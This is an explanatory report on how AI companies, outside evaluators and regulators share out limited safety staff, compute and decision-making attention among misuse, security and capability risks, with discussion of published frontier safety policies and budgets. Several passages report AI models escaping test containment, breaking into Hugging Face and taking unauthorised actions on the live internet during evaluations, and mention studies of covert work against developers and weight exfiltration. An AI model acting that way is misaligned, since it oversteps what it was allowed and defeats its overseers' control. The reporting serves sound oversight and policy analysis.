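# How AI companies and regulators divide limited safety staff among risks that arise together

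## What safety staff have to share out, and among which risks

AI companies, the outside groups that test their models, and the government bodies that oversee both have to divide a limited supply of skilled people and computing power among several kinds of risk. The work includes testing new models for dangerous abilities, catching customers who use a model for crime, and keeping thieves and intruders out of the companies' own systems. These jobs often need the same people, because few specialists know both how a large AI model behaves and how an attacker works.

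In an invented but ordinary week, a developer (a company that builds AI models) has five specialists with that double knowledge, which gives it 25 working days. On Monday a new model needs pre-release tests that will take 15 of those days. On Tuesday another firm reports that somebody seems to be using one of the developer's existing models to break into the firm's network, and tracing the accounts will take 8 days. On Wednesday a monitoring tool flags odd logins on the servers that hold unreleased models, and finding out whether anyone got in will take 10 days. Any two of these jobs would fit into the week, but all three need 33 days, 8 more than the team has, even though nobody planned badly for any single risk.

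The team has run out of safety capacity, which is the skilled staff time, computing power ("compute"), model access and management attention available for reducing AI risk. The jobs competing for this capacity are concurrent incidents, meaning incidents that need the same people or equipment in the same period.

### Three groups of risk

Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected a spying operation that targeted roughly 30 organisations and that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, its staff then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and warning the targets.

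Security risk is the risk that someone steals or breaks into a developer's models or systems, or that the developer contains them poorly. A thief would mainly want a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company's security staff concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

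A capability concern is about what a model can do and may do of its own accord, including escaping human control and speeding up AI research. Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals, that it is plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams in fields that include AI itself. This would matter even if nobody stole or abused a model, because research could then move faster than the people trying to make it safe.

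Other writers group the risks differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's strategy paper, distinguishes misuse, misalignment (an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent), mistakes, and structural risks that no single person or system could have prevented. It treats security as a defence against misuse and misalignment rather than as a separate group. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as Inside Privacy summarises it, uses malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy that works, which is sensible for planning research. For staffing, it makes more sense to group them by who does the work, and security clearly needs staff time of its own. Anthropic's roadmap similarly divides its technical goals into security, safeguards against misuse,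 and alignment, which is the effort to make models behave as their developers intend.

Some incidents involve more than one of these risks, though. When a model escapes its test environment, the escape is both a security failure and a capability concern. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them during a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes faults in both the containment and the models' conduct. Anthropic's models had reached real computer systems through a badly configured test environment, and the company blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems.

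Closing the security hole and explaining why the model looked for it are separate jobs, one for a security engineer and the other for an alignment researcher, and either can be done without the other. An incident of this sort therefore takes people from two teams at once, often to read the same logs. Shah and colleagues expected such mixtures of risks, giving the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy out its own weights. They reasonably advise applying the remedies for each risk involved, which means that a single incident draws on both teams' budgets.

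### What is scarce, and what money can buy quickly

Money buys compute faster than it buys the other three parts of safety capacity. A developer can also take compute from research, though this slows progress. Outside testers have less room to add compute. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from the summer of 2026, describes benchmarks that are becoming too expensive to build because larger tests use more and more compute. Some other inputs also have a market price. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one hacking benchmark would require him to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

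Specialists take longer to recruit. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) contrasts the United States government's hiring system, which typically takes months, with crises in which days matter. Private firms may recruit faster, but new hires still have to learn the systems before they can help much in an emergency.

More compute can even make the shortage of people worse. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was running automated reviews of its models' training environments, and a human had to decide on every environment the software flagged. Better detection gave the same reviewers a longer queue, and faulty environments accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them.

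Outside testers cannot buy more time with a model before its release. Some told Axios that they now get days where they once had weeks, and researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. The developer sets both limits. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, says the limits exist because the arrangement is voluntary, so testers depend on the company's permission and have to maintain good relations with it. A developer could give testers more time by delaying a release, but it would lose revenue and ground to competitors.

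The last resource to share out is the attention of the people who can order a pause. Hiring does little to increase it, because the authority to halt an expensive training run becomes pointless if too many people hold it. A company can instead reduce the demands on these people by deciding beforehand what should happen by default. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set out to write clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to find a senior manager in the middle of the night, but the rule will also stop some harmless work.

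### Prioritisation, triage and surge capacity

These three terms refer to decisions made at different times, though people often use them interchangeably to mean coping with too much work. A company can be good at one kind of decision and very bad at another.

Prioritisation means deciding in advance how to divide safety capacity among risks. On 5 May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September and put the resources into a long list of more ordinary security improvements, because it judged that these would benefit safety more. That judgement compares marginal risk reduction, which is how much risk falls when a task gets one more unit of staff or compute. Anthropic gave no figures, so an outsider cannot check the judgement, but it did record the change and the reason.

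Triage comes later, when there are more incidents than staff can handle. Staff decide which to deal with first by quickly guessing how severe each one is, and they can guess wrong. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its test agents. The on-call staff traced the activity and decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The intrusion into Hugging Face followed about two weeks later.

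Surge capacity means extra people or resources that an organisation can bring in quickly and release afterwards. In the security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before it returned to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer. These exit criteria matter as much as the transfer, because without them the company would have reorganised permanently and had nobody left to reassign the next time.

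Surge capacity has to be brought in during an emergency. This also distinguishes it from slack, which is capacity that an organization already has and keeps unassigned in normal times so that it is free when an emergency occurs.

In the invented week, prioritisation would be a rule, agreed in January, that suspected break-ins come before reports of misuse. Triage would be the team leader's decision on Wednesday to let the account tracing wait or to ask for a later release date. Surge capacity would be engineers lent by a product team. Slack would be a sixth specialist with no fixed assignment, who would add five days of work but still leave the team three days short. A good priority list is of little use on Wednesday night if nobody present has the authority to apply it, and a plan to recruit six people by next year would not help this week.

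### Why separate plans fail

The simplest reason is that staff time is limited. A specialist who spends a day on the break-in can't spend it on the pre-release tests, so nobody can judge whether the break-in deserves ten days without knowing what other work is waiting. Three plans that are each sound on their own can together require more days than the team has.

Work on one risk can also increase another. To find out how well a model can hack, testers run it with reduced safeguards, which makes it more dangerous if it escapes. Work to prevent escapes can also limit this testing. After its July incidents, Anthropic suspended outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models while it improved containment. That was a defensible security decision, but while the suspension lasted, it interrupted one source of knowledge about what those models could do.

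Incidents are also linked, sometimes by a common cause, which is one underlying fault that produces several incidents at about the same time. The three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July all came from a misconfiguration in one outside evaluation environment. One company's disclosure can also create unplanned work for another. Anthropic began to review its old test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, and found that the earliest incident dated from April, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress.

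Separate teams still have some advantages. Responsibility is clearer, and a misuse investigator who cannot be reassigned will keep working on misuse during a long security emergency. But these are reasons to reserve part of a supply of staff that the risks share.

### Who holds the capacity

Developers have most of the resources for safety work and nearly all the information. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models, set the release dates and still do much of the testing themselves.

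A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models. OpenAI uses outsiders to run independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, to review its methods, and to probe models directly in trials with subject experts. In November 2026 it also signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to carry out assessments from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks, which include an Apollo study of whether models could covertly work against their developers.

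How much these assessors will see is in dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

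The evaluators' independence is also disputed. METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses those from employees of the leading AI companies. Even so, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. Companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small. Its size would limit capacity even if nobody doubted the evaluators' independence, because several developers in trouble in the same month will call the same few people.

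Government testing institutes do similar work with public money. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that the institute has evaluated leading models since November 2023. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both worked with Anthropic to test the company's safeguards. Their testing also carries a security risk. In August 2026, the UK institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

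Regulators and other public authorities can legally compel companies to act, while an institute relies on their cooperation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. Curi found that the White House was still relying on a voluntary framework in September. Legal action also takes up staff time, since the employees best able to answer an investigator's questions are often the ones repairing the fault.

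### Six kinds of evidence

Written policies are the easiest evidence to find about how these bodies divide their capacity, but they record intentions, and a company can revise them, as Anthropic's change log shows. Staffing figures better reflect practice, but they depend on whom the company chooses to count as safety staff.

Case reports describe real decisions made under pressure, but the company that made the decisions usually writes the report or sets the terms for it. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had a total of six days on OpenAI's premises to study the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could redact their account, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

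Experiments on whether AI tools can take over some of the work allow cleaner comparisons, but they test narrow tasks that may not resemble a week when several risks arise at once. Formal models give exact rules for dividing a budget, but those rules depend on how much each extra person reduces risk, which nobody has measured well. Emergency medicine and other sectors offer long-used designs for reserves and triage, but their staff have seen most kinds of emergency before, which AI safety staff often have not.

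## What the companies' written safety policies put first

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy about the worst harms that their models might cause. The three policies work in roughly the same way. The company picks a few dangerous abilities, describes how strong each must be before it becomes a serious danger, and lists the safeguards that a model at that level needs. Such a rule is a threshold trigger. The policies contain no staffing plans, but the choice of risks affects whose work the company has to finish, because a risk without a threshold usually can't hold up a release.

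### OpenAI's three tracked risks

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. It reserves the policy for severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk has to pass five tests to get onto the list:

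- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to the harm.
- Measurable: testers can build evaluations that closely track the danger.
- Severe: the harm meets the definition above.
- Net new: people could not already do this, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm strikes at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it from following.

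The second test excludes several risks from full tracking. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower list of "Research Categories", which its staff study without full tracking. It cited the physical barriers to building such weapons and said nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The lower list also contains long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and autonomous replication (surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown). OpenAI had tracked both under an older heading, but moved them down because it thought its accounts of how the harm would happen were still immature.

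This rule makes sense for the people who run evaluations, since they can't run a test that doesn't exist. It is less convincing as a rule for the whole safety budget, because a risk that nobody can measure yet may need more researchers than one with a good test. Most worries about a model acting on its own involve risks that nobody can measure yet.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether, arguing that it fell outside the definition of severe harm and that many of its problems need solutions from society at large. The company has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how it meets Californian and European rules. That document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework the foundation of its approach, so the company now has two lists of serious risks that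 don't match.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and is responsible for providing resources for the work. The board can reverse the decision, but the advisory group can't block one by withholding its advice. The person accountable for product delays therefore also decides how many people work on the safeguards that would cause them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

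### The revision that OpenAI announced in August

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. It had apparently not published a new version by 1 December. The company's practice seems to have changed faster than its policy. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new processes, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development to the next.

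The gap matters because the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of any model that reaches its upper threshold, Critical, until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold, but Astra reached it first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated the model Critical for cybersecurity and set out stronger safeguards, while still linking to the 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. Outsiders can check Astra against the safeguards in those posts, but the framework contains no Critical standard written before Astra's capabilities were known.

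### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fifth version that year. Two of its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known type of weapon, and the second if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to make a new one. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a global catastrophe.

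The remaining threshold is automated research. Anthropic will consider a model to have reached it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold specifically for hacking, which OpenAI tracks as one of its three main risks. This is surprising because Anthropic's best-known misuse case was a hacking campaign. Anthropic also has no equivalent of OpenAI's five tests. It limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and promises to explain how it chose them in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The two companies have similar models but chose different risks, so neither list can follow from the evidence alone.

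Anthropic's change log reveals more about its priorities than its list of thresholds does. In 2024 the company downgraded autonomous replication from a threshold to a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and preparation but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. In May 2025 it dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. It argued that the biological threat behind the standard came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions whatever the request) was more likely to lead to this than an employee stealing the weights. This is an argument about marginal risk reduction, although Anthropic did not use the term. It implies that a month of work on jailbreaks would prevent more harm than a month on rogue employees. The argument would fail if the main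 danger were a hostile government that needed just one copy of the model.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer's duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must also approve it.

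### Google DeepMind's sorting of risks

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, uses Critical Capability Levels. To set one, staff work out how a model could cause severe harm and the minimum ability it would need to play a part. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration of AI research, with a more exploratory approach to misalignment. The first version, in 2024, had a separate category for autonomy, which the company dropped the following year. The third version added manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list. When a model reaches a level, the company's internal governance bodies review the response.

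Shah and colleagues explain the reasons for such choices more clearly in their 2025 strategy paper. They divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrate on the first two. In misuse and misalignment, a malicious person or the AI system itself is working against the safeguards, and ordinary engineering does not prepare a developer for an opponent. Mistakes involve no opponent, and Shah and colleagues expect normal safety practice, such as testing and a gradual release, to keep severe accidents fairly rare. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't create.

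OpenAI gave much the same reason for dropping persuasion. The reason is fair for one company, because its staff should work where they can make a difference. But if every developer follows it, none of them will assign safety staff to structural risks, and someone else will have to staff that work.

### Whether alignment work can increase misuse

Shah and colleagues treat misuse and misalignment as separate problems with separate remedies. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or Misuse? The AGI Alignment Tradeoff* that the remedies can work against each other in future AI agents with general intelligence.

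1. A very capable system with goals that its developers did not intend could cause a catastrophe.
2. A very capable system that does what people want could also cause one, if the people in control of it want something terrible.
3. Many current alignment techniques make systems better at doing what the people in control want.
4. Progress with these techniques therefore reduces the danger of misalignment but plausibly increases the danger of misuse.

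Premise 3 is the most questionable, because alignment can aim at something other than obedience. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that some approaches to alignment would, in principle, not raise the risk of misuse. OpenAI describes two kinds of alignment among its safeguards. "Instruction alignment" means a model understands and follows the instructions of its user or the surrounding system. "Value alignment" means it applies human values in unfamiliar situations. A model that did so reliably should refuse to help a poisoner, whatever the poisoner told it.

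Refusals can be removed, which weakens this reply. Someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the model may keep much of the reliability it gained from alignment training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend making models robust against attack, controlling what AI systems can do, and above all good governance. These recommendations seem right, but they add work for the staff who handle misuse and security.

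If the argument holds, alignment work can increase misuse risk as well as take staff away from misuse safeguards. Suppose a month of alignment work removes 5 units of misalignment risk but adds 2 units of misuse risk, while a month of work on misuse safeguards removes 4 units of misuse risk and adds no misalignment risk. A manager who looks only at each team's own target will choose alignment, because 5 is more than 4. Counting both risks, the misuse work is better, because the alignment work removes only 3 units overall. Nobody has measured the real figures, and the effect may be small for models whose weights are secure. But a company that plans alignment and misuse work in separate documents would be unlikely to notice it.

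### How a threshold divides up staff time

The policies don't guarantee any staff time for a risk below its threshold, so managers may fund the work generously or leave it until next year. Once a risk crosses the threshold, the safeguards must be ready before the release, even if that delays the launch. This rule is easy to state and check, but it makes demand for staff jump at the threshold, though the danger probably grows gradually.

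Companies limit the sudden increase in work at a threshold by starting early. OpenAI promises to begin work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, more than three weeks before it was confident that the model had them. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, but that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway (Anthropic, 2026). Treating a possible crossing as a real one is safer, but it also creates more work sooner.

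Thresholds may also come in clusters. A better model is often better at biology, hacking and research at once, so a single training run can be the common cause of several crossings. At the lower of its two levels, High, OpenAI requires the following:

| Threshold crossed | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external release | None listed |
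| Cybersecurity | Yes | Before external release | Before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | None listed | None listed |

Suppose a model reaches High in both biology and cybersecurity in the same month. In this invented case, the security controls take 20 person-weeks and cover both thresholds, the misalignment safeguards take 10, the biological misuse safeguards 20 and the cyber misuse safeguards 30. Five specialists would need 16 weeks to complete all 80 person-weeks of work.

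The framework's deadlines determine part of the order. Security controls apply while OpenAI is still developing the model, so the team does them first and finishes at the end of week 4. Large-scale internal use normally comes before release, so the misalignment safeguards are next, and they are ready by the end of week 6. Both sets of misuse safeguards are due by external release, and OpenAI gives no rule for which to do first. The team could have the biology safeguards ready after week 10 by starting with them, or the cyber safeguards ready after week 12 by starting with those. Either way, OpenAI can't release the model until the end of week 16.

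The order seems to matter only when something interrupts the plan. If the company wants to give a few outside firms early access in week 13, only one set of safeguards will be ready, and which one depends on a choice nobody had to justify. Or the chief executive may want to release in week 12, when the team has done 60 of its 80 person-weeks of work. The framework forbids a release without sufficient safeguards, but people have to judge what is sufficient, and a tired team with a deadline may judge leniently. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that the framework sets no level of assurance for the safeguards and so is not much of a commitment.

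OpenAI does give one reason that could break the tie. Under cybersecurity, it warns that a model able to get past sandboxing (the isolation of a model from other systems) or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. That is a good argument for putting containment first, and the Hugging Face breach strengthened it, but OpenAI has not made it a rule. A crossing at the Critical level would take precedence in practice, because it halts development. OpenAI also published an order for a related task in August, when it began moving its research into more secure computing environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

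Anthropic's policy is less specific about what comes first. If one of its models could both help with known biological weapons and automate research, the company would maintain its existing ASL-3 protections against the weapons threat. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects, complete logging of its AI development, alignment assessments and better internal attempts to break its own safeguards. It doesn't rank these measures, and it describes its roadmap targets as public goals rather than hard commitments. Under its firmest deadline, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones.

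### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. The policy was based on a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, removed that unconditional commitment.

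Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful firms set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had stopped. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The policy doesn't require a delay when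 a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it can still pause in any circumstances, and it suspended some of its work in the summer of 2026.

Critics answer that the old text was plainly unconditional, and they are right about that. They argue that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that in 2023, so the change is a large one rather than a clarification. It is harder to say whether Anthropic was wrong to change the text, because that depends on how other developers would respond to a pause, and no leading developer has tried a long one. The weakest part of the company's case is that it would judge the state of the race itself, when it had the most to lose by stopping.

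When a safety team had too few staff to keep up, the old rule meant a later release, but under the new rule the company might go ahead and explain why in a Risk Report.

OpenAI has a similar but narrower exception. It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and admit the change publicly, and it must stay more protective than the rival. At the end of November 2026, the company asked leading developers to agree on shared capability thresholds so that careful developers would not lose business, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI is ready to give up superintelligence if humanity cannot control it*. Shared thresholds would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone if someone could enforce them.

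### What staff actually spend their time on

Safety policies seldom show how much time staff spend on each risk. Anthropic's change log contains one exception. The company's first policy required a full round of evaluations every three months. Anthropic found that this forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods, and one round finished three days late because staff were still improving it. So in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months.

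The policies otherwise don't say how many staff or how much compute each duty requires. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reserves a minimum share of either for safety in these policies. OpenAI requires on-call security staff around the clock for models at the High level, but does not say how many, or whether they can have other jobs. It also has a fast track for urgent risks, which speeds up the advisory group's decision but does not add staff to carry it out.

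In 2025 OpenAI lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuously attacking its own safeguards to test them. Those attacks are better than drills at finding a weak filter, but a drill would show whether the emergency plans for every risk rely on the same few people. A company could follow its written policy fully without finding that out.

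## Staff, money and compute: the figures for companies and outside evaluators

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to publish a safety budget or a current count of their safety staff. The best public figures come from former employees, journalists, and the documents Anthropic had to file before selling shares. An outsider can use these figures to estimate Anthropic's size and compute spending, but must mostly guess the share that goes to safety.

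### Counting safety staff

The share of a company's employees who work on safety depends on which jobs are counted. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees has 80 alignment researchers, 120 people who investigate misuse and 300 security engineers. Safety staff make up 1.6 percent of the company if only the alignment researchers count, and 10 percent if all three groups do. Both figures are accurate, so a company that wants to look careful will prefer to cite 10 percent, while a former employee who thinks it reckless will prefer 1.6 percent.

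Public counts of OpenAI's safety staff have this problem, and they are also old. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI, gave Fortune a figure based on a count of people who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* repeats his figure. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, published in May 2024, counted departures in two other ways.

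| Source | Who was included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in The Decoder | OpenAI staff working on AGI safety | About 30, of whom about 16 remained |
| Transformer | People known for their concerns about AI safety, including policy and governance staff | 8 had recently left |
| Transformer | Research contributors to one OpenAI safety announcement of December 2023 | 10, of whom 3 remained |

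All three counts suggest that OpenAI lost many specialists in one field quickly. They provide little information about staff who handle ordinary misuse or security, and they can't be used to work out a figure for 2026. Google DeepMind is even harder to assess from outside because the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet, cover the whole group.

Even an accurate headcount would leave out how much compute each person can use. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's research found that many employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI resources a day at work. At $20,000 a day for 220 working days, one employee would use $4.4 million worth a year. Two ten-person safety teams could get vastly different amounts of work done if only one had resources on that scale.

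### What Anthropic's share prospectus reveals

Anthropic published its IPO prospectus on 26 October 2026. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the last 12 months. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 5,000 employees, and adding the missing quarter's revenue would raise that estimate. The 150 or so product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security and related work in the spring would be at most 3 percent of its staff.

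Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. The Indian Express reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put its future compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Mint later reported commitments of $900.9 billion for long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, plus another $150 billion to $175 billion without fixed dollar amounts.

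Anthropic seems to have enough money to hire another hundred specialists, though finding them is harder than paying them. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. If each specialist cost $2 million a year, a made-up but generous figure, the hundred would use about 0.15 percent of that cash annually.

Neither Mint nor The Indian Express reports figures from the prospectus for safety headcount, budget or share of compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* explains that a $200 million commitment is for work with governments on how AI changes economies and society. This work may be worth doing, but it doesn't add to safety capacity, since the economists it pays for can't trace an intruder or test a model for dangerous abilities.

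A company's safety spending can be hard to identify within a large compute bill, even if the company isn't trying to hide it. Anthropic needs compute to develop models, to run Claude for customers, and to run Claude for its own staff, who by September were getting 90 percent of their code contributions from it. If these uses draw on one pool of chips, a safety experiment has no separate price, but it takes chips that the company could have used that week for something else, such as serving paying customers or training the next model.

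A shared pool of compute helps in an emergency because managers can give an investigation more without buying any. But without a guaranteed minimum, a safety team has to argue for its share every time, often against work that brings in revenue. The accounting is also ambiguous. For example, a test of how well a model does AI research helps both the people trying to improve the model and the people worried about automated research, so either group could put it on its own budget.

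According to the prospectus, Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. The company spent about $1.5 billion a month on compute in the first half of the year, but the delay presumably cost much less than that because the chips could do other work in the meantime. Anthropic mainly lost time against its competitors, which doesn't appear in the accounts. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would be understandable in a document written for investors.

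Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. On revenue of $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. Mint suspects these customers include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers, so the figure is a poor measure of dangerous misuse. The company keeps earning from a suspicious account while it investigates, so hiring more investigators costs it some revenue as well as their salaries, which gives it an awkward incentive to hire fewer. Anthropic says it expects the proportion to fall as enforcement improves.

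### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In 2023 OpenAI gave the kind of figure that is missing from the prospectus. It promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This in effect reserved a minimum share for safety work. The compute was for a new group called Superalignment, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led.

Both men resigned in May 2024. According to Transformer, Leike said that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that products had taken priority over safety. OpenAI closed the team the same week and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Its statement did not address the team's compute, and neither side said how much the team had received.

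Leike was well placed to know how much compute his team had received, and he had little reason to invent a shortage. But a team can struggle for compute whenever its share is less than it needs, so we can't tell from his complaint alone how far OpenAI fell short.

The wording of the promise makes it even harder to check. Transformer describes it as 20 percent of the company's total compute, but OpenAI promised 20 percent of what it had secured at the time. Suppose that was 100 units, so the team's share was 20. If the company later has 1,000 units, those 20 are only 2 percent of the total. OpenAI could say it had kept its promise while critics objected that safety was getting a tenth of what the public had been led to expect. OpenAI could also give the team very little at first and promise the rest for later. To make such a pledge checkable, a company would have to state the total and the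 dates, and let an outsider see its usage records.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The argument about OpenAI's Preparedness team concerns how the company arranges its specialists. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* says that Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" before the company sold shares to the public. Engadget calls the changes staff cuts, but Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job.

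OpenAI told Constantin's publication that it had not disbanded the team. It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, separate senior people are responsible for cyber and for biology. The Financial Times placed them inside existing teams, and OpenAI also mentioned the self-improvement lead and named their manager. The remaining disagreement may partly be over what counts as a "team". If people who used to work together now sit in separate groups and share only a manager, one side can say the team has gone while the other says it still exists.

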